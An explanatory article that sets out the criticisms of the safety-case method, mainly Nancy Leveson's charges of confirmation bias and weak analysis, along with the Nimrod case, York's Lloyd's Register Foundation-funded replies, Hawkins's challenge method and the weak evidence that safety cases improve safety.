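# Criticisms of the safety-case approach funded by Lloyd's Register Foundation, and York's replies

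## What is a safety case, and how did York come to apply it to machine learning?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, developers of new defence, nuclear and rail systems need one to get regulatory approval. Since 2018 Lloyd's Register Foundation, a UK charity, has funded a programme at the University of York that extends the method to robots, self-driving vehicles and other systems that use machine learning.

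The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that people whose job is to argue for safety tend to overlook signs of danger. Her main paper on the subject dates from 2011, seven years before the York programme began, and deals with safety cases in general. Other critics doubt that anyone can complete a safety argument when a component has learned its behaviour from data. York researchers concede part of each objection and dispute the rest.

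### The parts of the argument

Tim Kelly, a York computer scientist, did much to give safety cases their present form. Kelly (2003) writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that a safety case exists to give other people, usually a regulator, "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system will be acceptably safe when used in a stated context. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the argument has to say how much risk is tolerable. The context matters because almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong way; Kelly's example is a house brick.

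Kelly also distinguished the argument from the document that contains it, so a company can have a report titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case in Kelly's sense. Many of the safety case reports Kelly had reviewed contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how the analysis bore on safety.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from York, is meant to make a safety case's argument visible. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six core symbols. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims, and a circle refers to an item of evidence. The other three symbols record context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows connect the symbols, and the rules forbid loops so no claim can support itself.

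Kelly's worked example is the control system of an industrial press, a machine that can trap an operator's hand. The top claim is that the control system's logic is free of faults. One strategy for supporting this claim is to show that the system meets all its safety requirements. The other is to show that it has none of the software hazards on a list, which appears beside the strategy as context. Five sub-claims follow from the two strategies.

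One sub-claim is that the press will abort if the operator lets go of the controls before the point of no return. This rests on a narrower claim, that the control program's condition for its "abort" step includes the button signal going false. The evidence is the program's state machine, a chart of its possible states and what moves it from one to another, which a reviewer can check directly. Another sub-claim is that the press can close unintentionally after the point of no return only if a component fails. For this, Kelly cites a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and the results of tests aimed at the hazard.

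A tidy GSN diagram can still present an unsound argument. The working group states that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that readers must judge whether the support is adequate.

### Why the conclusion stays open

Evidence of this kind cannot prove the top claim. The press will meet conditions that the testers didn't try, and the analysts listed only the hazards they thought of. Richard Hawkins, also at York, explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that safety arguments are therefore mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but never certain. He traces their form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out the elements of everyday argument in the 1950s. Data support a claim. A warrant is the reason for thinking that the data bear on the claim, and backing is whatever supports the warrant. A qualifier indicates how strongly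 the claim holds, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which it would fail.

In the press example, the test results are data for the claim about unintended closing. The warrant, which the diagram omits, is that these tests would have revealed an unintended closing if the software could cause one. A possible rebuttal is a sequence of button presses that no tester tried. A critic can accept every test result and still reject the argument by disputing the warrant.

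The University of York, in *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, prefers the word "abductive", meaning that the author draws the best conclusion the available evidence allows. The difference matters little to a regulator, because the conclusion is always open to challenge on either description.

GSN adopted Toulmin's claims and data more readily than his rebuttals. Engineers use its six core symbols to state a claim, support it or mark its limits. The working group did not add a standard way to draw challenges, meaning counter-arguments and counter-evidence, until the third version of the standard in May 2021. This delay is relevant to the charge of bias, though notation is a small part of how people reason. The working group now recommends a critical review of every diagram "to remove potential bias".

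### Who has to make the argument

Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator states which design features, tasks or analyses it requires, and a developer claims safety by complying. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets a safety goal and the developer must show that the system meets it, commonly with a safety case. Kelly described a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive to goal-based regulation.

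Kelly pointed out that prescriptive rules also contain a safety argument, namely that meeting the requirements achieves some degree of safety, but a third party has made it in advance. Goal-based regulation requires the developer or operator to make the argument instead. That party usually knows the system best but also has the most to gain from approval, which raises the question of bias.

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Hawkins singles out three British disasters that each strengthened the demand for operators to argue explicitly that what they run is safe: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Kelly, people on Piper Alpha and in the Clapham rail disaster knew something about safety, and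 standards existed, but nobody had demonstrated that designers and operators had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. The rail, defence, aviation, car and medical device industries have since adopted safety cases.

Goal-based regulation is most appealing where nobody yet has the experience to write good rules. The McDermid Square, a diagram of this idea, is named after John McDermid, the York professor who later led the Foundation's programme. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more extensive the argument and evidence must be, and the more independent the people who check them. A self-driving system on a public road would sit near the most demanding corner. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins treat the square as a theory that still needs testing. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would hardly improve the outcome for conventional aircraft braking software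 but would reduce accidents and incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously.

### From GSN to the Foundation's programme

York's work on notation began with an attempt to apply Toulmin's scheme directly. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a publicly funded project called ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) tried the scheme on industrial safety cases and found that engineers needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. A second project, ASAM-II, produced the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) by combining Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking goals into sub-goals. Its industrial partners included Lloyd's Register, the engineering services group whose profits now partly fund the Foundation. McDermid published on the approach in 1994, the year Kelly arrived as a research student. Kelly's doctoral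 thesis gave the notation a clear definition and a step-by-step method. The consultancy Adelard developed a parallel notation called Claims, Argument, Evidence.

Industry adopted GSN. Adelard reported that 75 per cent of UK military aircraft had a safety case that used it. York quoted this figure in a statement of its own research impact. The figure measures use, not benefit. An official review later called the safety case for one military aircraft, the RAF's Nimrod, "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak.

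Machine learning made the method harder to apply. York's *Standardisation and Practice* statement acknowledges that conventional certification relies on transparent and deterministic behaviour and on high confidence before deployment. In the press example, the reviewer could read the condition for "abort" in the state machine. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from a written specification, so a neural network that detects pedestrians contains no line defining a pedestrian for a reviewer to check. The York group also conceded that safety cases had traditionally assumed that engineers could assess risk once, before deployment. It called that assumption questionable from the start, and plainly invalid for systems that adapt while in use.

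The Foundation's 2016 review of robotics and autonomous systems had likewise named assurance and regulation among the biggest barriers to their benefits. On 9 November 2017 the University of York (2017) announced the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, with £10 million from the Foundation and £2 million from the university, for an initial five years from January 2018. McDermid was to lead it. York's share covered management and leadership, according to the programme's *AAIP Programme Overview* (2018), and other organisations were to carry out significant parts of the work. The programme ran until 2023 and, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, funded 26 demonstrator projects, trained more than 1,000 people and published 169 peer-reviewed papers.

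Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened on 3 April 2024, again as a partnership between the Foundation and the university. Lloyd's Register Foundation states in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* that its grant is worth £13.9 million from 2017 to 2028 and that the Centre is a £10 million partnership. It does not divide the grant between the programme and the Centre, and the partnership figure may include York's own contribution, so the two figures cannot be added together.

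The Foundation helped fund some of York's replies to the critics, but there is no record of it funding others. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge partial funding from the programme. The programme also published York's two main methods as its own guidance: AMLAS, for machine-learned components, in February 2021, and SACE, for whole autonomous systems in their surroundings, in August 2022. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) at the Centre, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents their approach as the Centre's work. Hawkins's 2025 paper on better safety-case practice names no funder.

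A 2026 paper by Simon Burton and colleagues credits a different funder, the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Longterm Wiki's *ARIA TA3* records a £460,000 grant from that agency to Burton and other York researchers, through the Centre, for work on AI in automated driving. The Foundation still has an indirect link to this work because it helps fund the Centre.

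The Foundation has a stake in the outcome. Its chief executive, Richard Clegg, said at the announcement that the assurance and regulation of these systems would be key to their uptake. This is a reason to read York's replies with some care, but hardly to dismiss them, because the 2021 paper, which the programme helped to fund, is blunt about the lack of evidence for safety cases.

### Two questions in dispute

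An engineer who starts from the claim "this system is safe" and looks for support may fall into confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a conclusion already held and overlook evidence against it. Some people who do not oppose the method share this worry. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models, describes the construction of a safety case as "an example of motivated reasoning" and prescribes a systematic search for counter-evidence as the remedy. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible, but they reject as false the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. People still disagree about how far a better process can correct the bias.

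The other question is whether the argument can be complete when behaviour is learned. This problem is older than machine learning. In one of the GSN standard's examples, an author argues that a system is safe because the developers have eliminated all its hazards, and attaches the assumption that they have identified every credible hazard. The standard defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Engineers can make that assumption plausible for a press with one operator and a short list of ways to trap a hand. They have far less basis for it when a car must recognise whatever appears in the road, using a component whose rules nobody wrote down. The warrant is also in doubt, because good results on test data support a claim about the road only if the data resemble what the car will meet there.

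## What does Leveson say is wrong with safety cases?

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, Leveson advised the presidential commission on the oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. She read everything she could find on the subject and then wrote a paper against a safety-case regime in the United States. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and she criticizes a regime in which the applicant chooses that argument.

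Three years later, Leveson (2014) summarized her argument against safety cases on a mailing list of safety engineers. In *NYTimes*, a thread prompted by a newspaper article on chemical accidents, she gave four reasons: bias, the expertise regulators would need, the number of regulators, and the lack of evidence that safety cases work. Andrew Rae, then at York, was among those who replied.

### Bias in the author and the reviewer

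Leveson argued that confirmation bias affects the reviewer of a safety case as well as its author. She judged most of the published safety cases she had seen to be incorrect, but gave no count. She expected that, unless the bias was combated, free-form arguments would protect people less well than prescriptive regulation based on past experience.

Her message cited no experiments, but Squair (2014), another engineer on the list, pointed in *NYTimes* to research since the 1970s on omission neglect, the tendency to overlook what a diagram leaves out. The experiments used fault trees, and Squair saw no reason why the same thing would not happen with GSN. That is a reasonable guess, but engineers also draw fault trees under prescriptive rules, so the finding counts against both regimes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) makes a stronger claim, that researchers have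 shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

### Assurance after the design is finished

Leveson's second complaint is about timing. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she says her July 2020 paper on GSN describes the difficulties of assuring a system after its design is complete, and the alternatives. Leveson and Thomas write in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) that early design decisions affect safety most and are the hardest to reverse. Late assurance therefore gives people a motive for the bias, since a team that discovers a problem in a finished product has a strong incentive to find a small patch and argue that the result is safe enough.

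Leveson and Thomas add that in many software accidents, perhaps most, the software did exactly what its specification required. The requirements were wrong, so a final check of the program against them would have found nothing.

York's researchers reply that engineers need not leave the safety case until the end, and they seem to be right about this. Leveson and Thomas direct the complaint at certification in general, not just at safety cases. Leveson's slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, list "Focus on compliance, not building in safety" among the reasons safety work wastes money. A prescriptive regime can easily encourage that focus.

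### Who can check a free-form argument?

If applicants may argue as they like, regulators must be able to judge any argument or method of analysis. Leveson doubted that many people, herself included, could do this well. She described a conversation with a European regulator who accepted applicants' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how his staff could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable if they did not understand the designs, and he had no answer.

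A shortage of inspectors makes the problem worse in the United States. By Leveson's figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 compliance staff for 105 installations, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. She concluded that a safety-case regime there would decay until there was no adequate oversight. She also reported, from calls she had received, that some American companies promoted safety cases as a way around rigorous procedural standards.

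Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, worked for the UK's Health and Safety Executive from 1991 to 2001 and helped to develop its offshore safety-case rules, so he has a stake in their reputation. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper that he wrote in 2011 and revised in 2014, he replies that compliance was neither cheap nor easy for British operators. They also had to follow rules about what a safety case contains, because the inquiry into Piper Alpha had recommended a mixture of goals and prescriptive rules.

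Wilkinson accepts what Leveson says about confirmation bias. His remedy is a strong regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case, and he faults her paper for neglecting this. That is sensible, but it requires staff that Leveson says the United States cannot hire. Britain has not always had them either. Rae (2014), in *NYTimes*, gave the example of Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005, where the regulator had never properly reviewed the safety report because it had too few staff. Rae's point was that weak review undermines any safety analysis, whether or not it comes with an argument.

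### What does the Nimrod accident show?

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated 30 years of the aircraft's history for *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009.

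The aircraft had a recent safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the process was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the safety case was written without involving the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Forty per cent of the risks still lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230.

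Leveson cites the accident as a warning in a statement on offshore drilling for the MIT Energy Initiative. She describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. She says the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave's own words largely support her. He called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe. He warned that GSN carries the same danger, since whoever draws a diagram begins with the conclusion.

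Haddon-Cave still recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases, write them in-house with a major role for operators, and rename them "Risk Cases". His review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that a safety case drawn up with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He also agreed with York's McDermid and Kelly that a safety case's author should argue that the risks are under control, and say where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

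Nimrod is therefore weaker evidence for either side than it first appears. People believed the aircraft was safe before anyone wrote the safety case, and they would probably have brought that belief to any other form of analysis. On the other hand, Haddon-Cave's judgement about a competent safety case is hypothetical. A competent hazard analysis, which Leveson also wants, should have found fuel next to a hot pipe with or without an argument built on it. A simple rule against signing off a case with open risks might also have saved the aircraft, which is a modest point in favour of prescription.

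### Goals without the means to check them

On 4 February 2014 Rae tried to sort out what the people on the mailing list were disagreeing about. He listed six concerns:

- A purely goal-based approach may lead engineers to neglect good design principles or safety processes.
- It may draw effort away from design and into calculating risk.
- An explicit argument may increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder.
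- Safety cases do not replace competent review, and they increase the need for an adversarial one.
- An explicit argument may help where the rules leave engineers a choice, because they have to justify what they chose.
- Custom and culture may matter more than any choice of regulation.

He wrote that only the third was a matter of scientific disagreement. On review, he thought Leveson was arguing that strong prescription reduces the effort required.

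Leveson replied the same day that she was less concerned about effort than about regulators moving towards goal-based standards before engineers had techniques for determining whether a design met the goals. She said review could not make up for inadequate analysis. Her example was a new goal-based standard for air traffic control, which many agencies and experts from both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted. Her team easily found important cases missing from the supporting analysis. She said the analysts had assumed that only component failures cause accidents, and had pulled probabilities "from thin air", particularly for human behaviour.

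This objection is different from the one about bias, and arguably better, because an honest author and a hostile reviewer can both miss a hazard that their shared method cannot reveal.

Until something better exists, Leveson prefers the approach of MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, which requires developers to plan and carry out specified tasks, including hazard analysis. She claims only that this is better than setting goals that nobody can yet check.

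She would like them to use her own hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the idea that accidents happen when a system fails to keep behaviour within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works. The analyst maps who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives, then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. For the industrial press, the analyst would ask when a command to close could injure someone and why the controller might give it. For example, the control program might wrongly register the operator's hand as clear. A fault tree built only from broken parts would not include that case if the sensor was working as designed but could not detect the hand.

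STPA directs attention towards harm, which should help reduce bias. A developer can cite an STPA study as evidence in a safety argument, so STPA is not an alternative to a safety case in the way that MIL-STD-882 is.

### Do accident records settle the matter?

Leveson's 2011 paper claims that some industries with safety cases and goal-based regulation, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson found no source for this claim in the paper and said that published North Sea data did not support it. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime started, so they cannot show what effect it had.

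He also complained that Leveson had made too little use of a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. The review found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, partly because some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. It found mixed views on safety culture, and it dealt with perceived benefits and disadvantages rather than a measured fall in accidents.

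Leveson's positive example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. She says the navy lost a submarine every two or three years before 1963, when the *Thresher* sank, and none after it created SUBSAFE in response. In fact the *Scorpion* sank in 1968, though the navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE. Wilkinson objects that detailed rules are practical for the navy because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of submarine. Offshore companies operate many kinds of rig and platform, and even similar ones usually differ in design and equipment.

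Civil aviation, her other example, has an excellent safety record under largely prescriptive rules. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reports that investigators have traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements, but none to software that departed from its requirements. He adds that this record may not carry over to unfamiliar systems, because such guidelines codify experience with earlier systems and may miss new ways that an unfamiliar one can fail.

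Days before citing aviation's record, Leveson herself had told the mailing list that linking countries' accident rates to how they regulate was "dicey at best", because industries, politics and cultures differ. She noted that Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases. The same caution applies to the safety records of aircraft and submarines. Her demand for a scientific comparison is fair, but she had no such comparison for prescriptive regulation either.

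### Does a prescribed process escape the bias?

Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, told Leveson he thought any regime was vulnerable to confirmation bias, because a developer always presents evidence to a regulator and can select the facts. Leveson replied that following a required process is "not subject to confirmation bias", because the developer does not choose what to tell the regulator and so cannot leave out negative evidence.

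Leveson is right about one kind of selection, because a company cannot submit only its good test results if the rules require all of them. A rule that requires a particular design feature leaves even less room for wishful thinking, because an inspector can see, for example, whether an aircraft has a fire suppression system in a given bay.

Hazard analysis, by contrast, requires someone to imagine what could go wrong and decide which possibilities are credible. An analyst who already believes that the system is safe can complete every required task and still list too few hazards. In Leveson's air traffic example, the analysts used fault trees, a standard method, so a rule that prescribed fault trees would not have helped them. In 2014, Rae knew of no standard that required STPA, and knew of several that omitted it from their lists of techniques. A prescriptive regime could therefore have entrenched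 the methods that Leveson considers inadequate.

Leveson's claim therefore holds best for rules about design features, which depend on experience. When a system is new, regulators have to ask for analysis instead, which again leaves room for bias. Wilkinson and Kelly both note that prescriptive rules also imply that a system that follows them is safe. If that is wrong, complying with the rules will not reveal it.

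Peter Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, asked why the engineers who check compliance for the US aviation regulator did not suffer badly from the bias. Ferrell (2014), an aviation consultant writing in *NYTimes*, credited the system because several people look at most of the data, and at least one of them should be free from cost and schedule pressure. He said the system breaks down under political pressure, or when reviewers check the form of the documents and neglect the technical content. He expected the same strengths and weaknesses if safety cases became the norm, which suggests that independence protects reviewers from the bias under either regime.

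Rae believed that bias was already a huge problem under prescriptive regulation and that an explicit argument was more likely to reduce it than to encourage it, but he did not regard this as established. He wrote that engineers produce evidence under either regime, so the open question is whether adding an argument helps or hinders the reviewer, and only evidence could answer it. He proposed testing whether reviewers find more weaknesses when the argument is explicit, and how far priming can lead them to believe that a system is safe. He was also uneasy about GSN in practice because it had no good public examples, he had heard stories of "GSN nightmares", and people stopped paying attention when shown an unfamiliar notation.

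After reading Rae's proposal for experiments, Leveson wrote that Rae "makes much sense." In the same message as the proposal, Rae had said that safety cases ought to do at least as well as prescriptive regulation if engineers used them properly, but that he was not convinced any industry consistently used them that way, with rail as a possible exception. He compared the method to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he would have to stop calling it a safe car.

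## Has York answered the charge of confirmation bias?

York's researchers have conceded much of the charge. In 2021 Habli and two colleagues accepted it as credible. One of them, Hawkins, wrote four years later that industry has some good safety cases but many more that it does not use effectively. He proposed that developers keep challenging their own argument as they write the safety case. The procedure is sensible, but his paper tries it on only one simple example, and it does little about hazards that the underlying analysis cannot reveal.

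York replies that engineers need not leave the safety case until the end, and this is true of the method. By 2000, researchers at York and Adelard were telling engineers to build the safety case alongside the system. But engineers often don't do this in practice. Hawkins himself lists after-the-fact assurance among the current weaknesses. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, seven of whom advised starting early. The researchers remarked that the safety literature often gives this advice and that industry rarely follows it.

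### How Hawkins's method works

Other researchers have tried to improve safety cases with new notations and software tools. Hawkins thinks engineers already have the notation they need and should change how they work. His method has six stages:

1. Draft one level of the risk argument, the part of the safety case that explains how the developers have dealt with each hazard.
2. Look for challenges to anything at that level, including its context and assumptions.
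3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then go back to the first stage and draft the next level.
5. Get a review from people who did not help to write the safety case, preferably at several milestones.
6. Monitor the system in use, and update the safety case when new evidence or a modification casts doubt on it.

The second stage differs most from common practice. Usually an outside reviewer looks for challenges once the safety case is complete, which leaves its developers free to think only about what supports it. Hawkins requires developers to look for challenges too, before they add another level of detail, and to treat each claim as a proposal that may turn out to be false.

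A challenge can rebut a claim directly, for example with a record of a failure that the developers said could not happen. It can also dispute the warrant, which is the link between the evidence and the claim. Hawkins calls this second kind of challenge undercutting.

Developers can rebut the challenge, or change the system or the argument. If the doubt is about whether a document or test result can be trusted, they can write a separate argument for trusting it, called a confidence argument. If it is about how people will use or maintain the system, they can write an operational argument, which the operator later supports with evidence such as maintenance records. If evidence against a claim could appear only after the system enters service, they can monitor for it.

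Hawkins recommends keeping a record of every challenge, including those that failed, but hiding it from the main diagram unless a reader asks for it. A reviewer can then see which objections the developers considered and why they dismissed them.

### The infusion pump

Hawkins's example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", meaning the developers have reduced the risk from every hazard as far as reasonably practicable. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the first draft has one claim for each. Hawkins then raises four challenges and one item of counter-evidence.

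| Challenge or counter-evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured. | A confidence argument about the document's authors, review and management |
| A user may modify the pump. | A rebuttal: tests before release show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the user's guide describes. | An operational argument that cites training and audits |
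| The hazard log may be incomplete. | A confidence argument about how engineers compiled the log, and a system for reporting new hazards during use |
| Experience with infusion pumps has revealed allergic reactions to their materials. | A fourth entry in the hazard log and a new claim in the risk argument |

The allergic reaction is the strongest example in the method's favour. An author who only gathered support for the first three claims could have produced a tidy argument that omitted a real hazard. But the information came from pumps already in use, and a prescriptive rule listing the known hazards of infusion pumps would have covered this one too. The example would be more persuasive if the search had found a hazard that nobody had seen before.

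It also does not achieve one of Hawkins's own aims, which is for the safety case to influence the design. None of the responses changes the pump. The developers add a claim about allergic reactions, but they still have to support it, perhaps by choosing different materials.

### Can developers challenge their own work?

There is a good case for asking developers to look for counter-evidence themselves. They know the system better than any outsider, and during development they can still change it cheaply. Hawkins also keeps the independent review, partly because outsiders may know of counter-evidence from elsewhere and notice assumptions that the developers never stated.

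The people suspected of bias also decide which challenges matter. Hawkins tells them to concentrate on significant challenges and leave out trivial ones, which they must do if they are to finish. He adds that a search may find nothing significant at some levels, and that checking in this way "builds confidence in the safety case". A thorough search justifies that confidence, but a team already convinced that its pump is safe may search half-heartedly, find nothing and become more confident anyway.

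The challenge about tampering shows how this could happen. The developers reply that they do not believe anyone could credibly modify the pump after it leaves the factory, and cite their own tests. They may well be right, but a reviewer would need to know what kinds of tampering they tried. If the record shows only that the developers defeated the challenge, a reviewer who ought to be suspicious could feel reassured.

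Who should challenge a safety case is partly an empirical question. In The Safety of Work's *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*, a podcast episode about the 2021 paper, David Provan suggested that independent, certified people might run safety cases, much as independent researchers run drug trials. His co-host Rae, who had by then left York for Griffith University, replied that many advocates think a safety case loses its value when a company hands it to outsiders, because insiders improve the design by working on the safety case. Rae suggested studying whether independence or inside knowledge leads to better designs.

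Hawkins's method uses insiders in the first stage and outsiders in the second. He could strengthen it by bringing operators into the second stage. The Nimrod's crews and engineers had no part in its safety case. Several practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed recommended involving people from outside the development team.

Like Hawkins, others want counter-arguments in the safety case. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, lists some in its published safety case. Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires developers to search for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail.

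Published examples suggest that the habit of recording doubts about a safety argument is far from universal. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers looked for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained both a public safety argument and doubts about it, known as defeaters. They often found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters. Even after adding arguments they had written themselves for small drones, they had only six arguments to work with. Companies keep most safety cases confidential, so private practice may be better or worse.

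### Does the method meet Leveson's point about analysis?

Leveson's other objection is harder for York to answer. She argues in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that traditional analysis does not give people the information they need to prevent losses in today's complex systems.

Hawkins raises this problem directly in his fourth challenge, that the hazard log may be incomplete. His first response is that qualified people followed a rigorous, clearly defined procedure and that others thoroughly reviewed the result. But evidence that people worked carefully does not show that their technique could have found a missing hazard. The flawed air traffic standard in Leveson's example might have passed the same test, because many experts had vetted it.

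Suppose the pump delivers exactly the dose that a patient enters, but its display leads some patients to enter ten times too much. No component has failed. The hazard log looks complete because it includes low blood sugar, but the display problem is missing from the causes. Developers who follow Hawkins's method could notice the omission when they reached the causes in the argument. To do so, they would need imagination or an analysis that covers how people and machines interact.

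Hawkins's second response is to collect reports of new hazards once the pump is in use. This can reveal what the analysis missed, and it is a reasonable way to learn about a mild skin reaction but not about overdoses, because the first report may concern a patient who has already been harmed.

Under Hawkins's method, engineers could use STPA to compile the hazard log, and a developer looking for challenges could object that the team had relied on fault trees alone, but the method doesn't require either step. Hawkins has therefore partly answered the charge of bias, but he leaves the choice of analysis, which Leveson cares about more, to the engineers.

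### Is there evidence that safety cases improve safety?

Eliminating confirmation bias would not show that safety cases are worthwhile. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli, Kelly and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries. They found that industries had adopted them because explicit reasoning seemed obviously better than implicit reasoning. They found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them.

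The available studies provide little evidence about whether safety cases reduce risk. A 2006 review of Britain's rules on major industrial hazards, which require operators to submit a safety report, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. The 2003 Vectra review dealt with perceived benefits. A 2010 study suggested that people in the Australian and New Zealand oil and gas sector still regarded the safety case as the most effective approach, despite poor implementation, but that is also a finding about opinion.

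One study of accident figures for Britain's railways found that significant train accidents per mile kept falling through privatisation in the 1990s, when the industry also adopted safety cases. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped sustain the trend while the industry was breaking up. They may be right, but whatever was already reducing accidents could have kept the rate falling even if safety cases had no effect.

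Researchers working for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) met the same obstacle when they studied offshore verification, a related set of rules. They meant to compare its costs and benefits with those of the certificates it had replaced. They had too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from other changes, so they interviewed people instead.

Practitioners' opinions are mixed. One safety analyst told Cheng and colleagues that writing down the argument made him notice assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. Some others worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit aspects of safety. Nine of the 45 people invited volunteered to take part, so the interviews show which views exist but not how common they are.

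Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, made the fullest attempt to establish what advocates believe. ("Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers properties such as security.) They drew on published work and interviews, and Habli and colleagues extract seven claims from their report:

- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
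- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They address modern problems of certification.
- They offer a more efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

None of these is an explicit claim that fewer people get hurt. Several concern the convenience of developers and regulators, and the first is so vague that almost any result would fit it. Habli and colleagues thought the claims were too broad to study easily.

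In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) offered narrower hypotheses. Each is that one kind of argument gives a certain person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For instance, a GSN diagram might help a regulator find more errors than a hazard log would. Habli and colleagues welcomed them but objected that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, which may matter more than the format. They also wanted theories of how a safety case changes what engineers do, since a researcher can observe the steps in such a theory without waiting for an accident.

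### The comparison York proposed

To show what a proper study might look like, Habli and colleagues outlined one on aircraft software. It would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log showing that all risks are low or tolerable, and developers' standard records under DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software. Only the safety case contains an explicit argument, so the study would address Rae's question on the mailing list about whether adding one helps.

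The researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers had understood and controlled the ways software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They would do this for braking and autonomous taxiing software, to test their hypothesis that rigour helps mainly with taxiing. Habli and colleagues also suggested that too much rigour could do harm there, because formal mathematics can hide uncertainty and make it harder to communicate.

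This design is fair because rival methods could turn out to work better. But accidents are so rare that five years might show no difference between the groups. Surveys could mislead too, because an engineer whom the argument has made overconfident will also report understanding the system better. Only observation, or a check against hazards the engineer doesn't know about, could distinguish overconfidence from real understanding. The authors admitted that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it, and they thought case studies more feasible.

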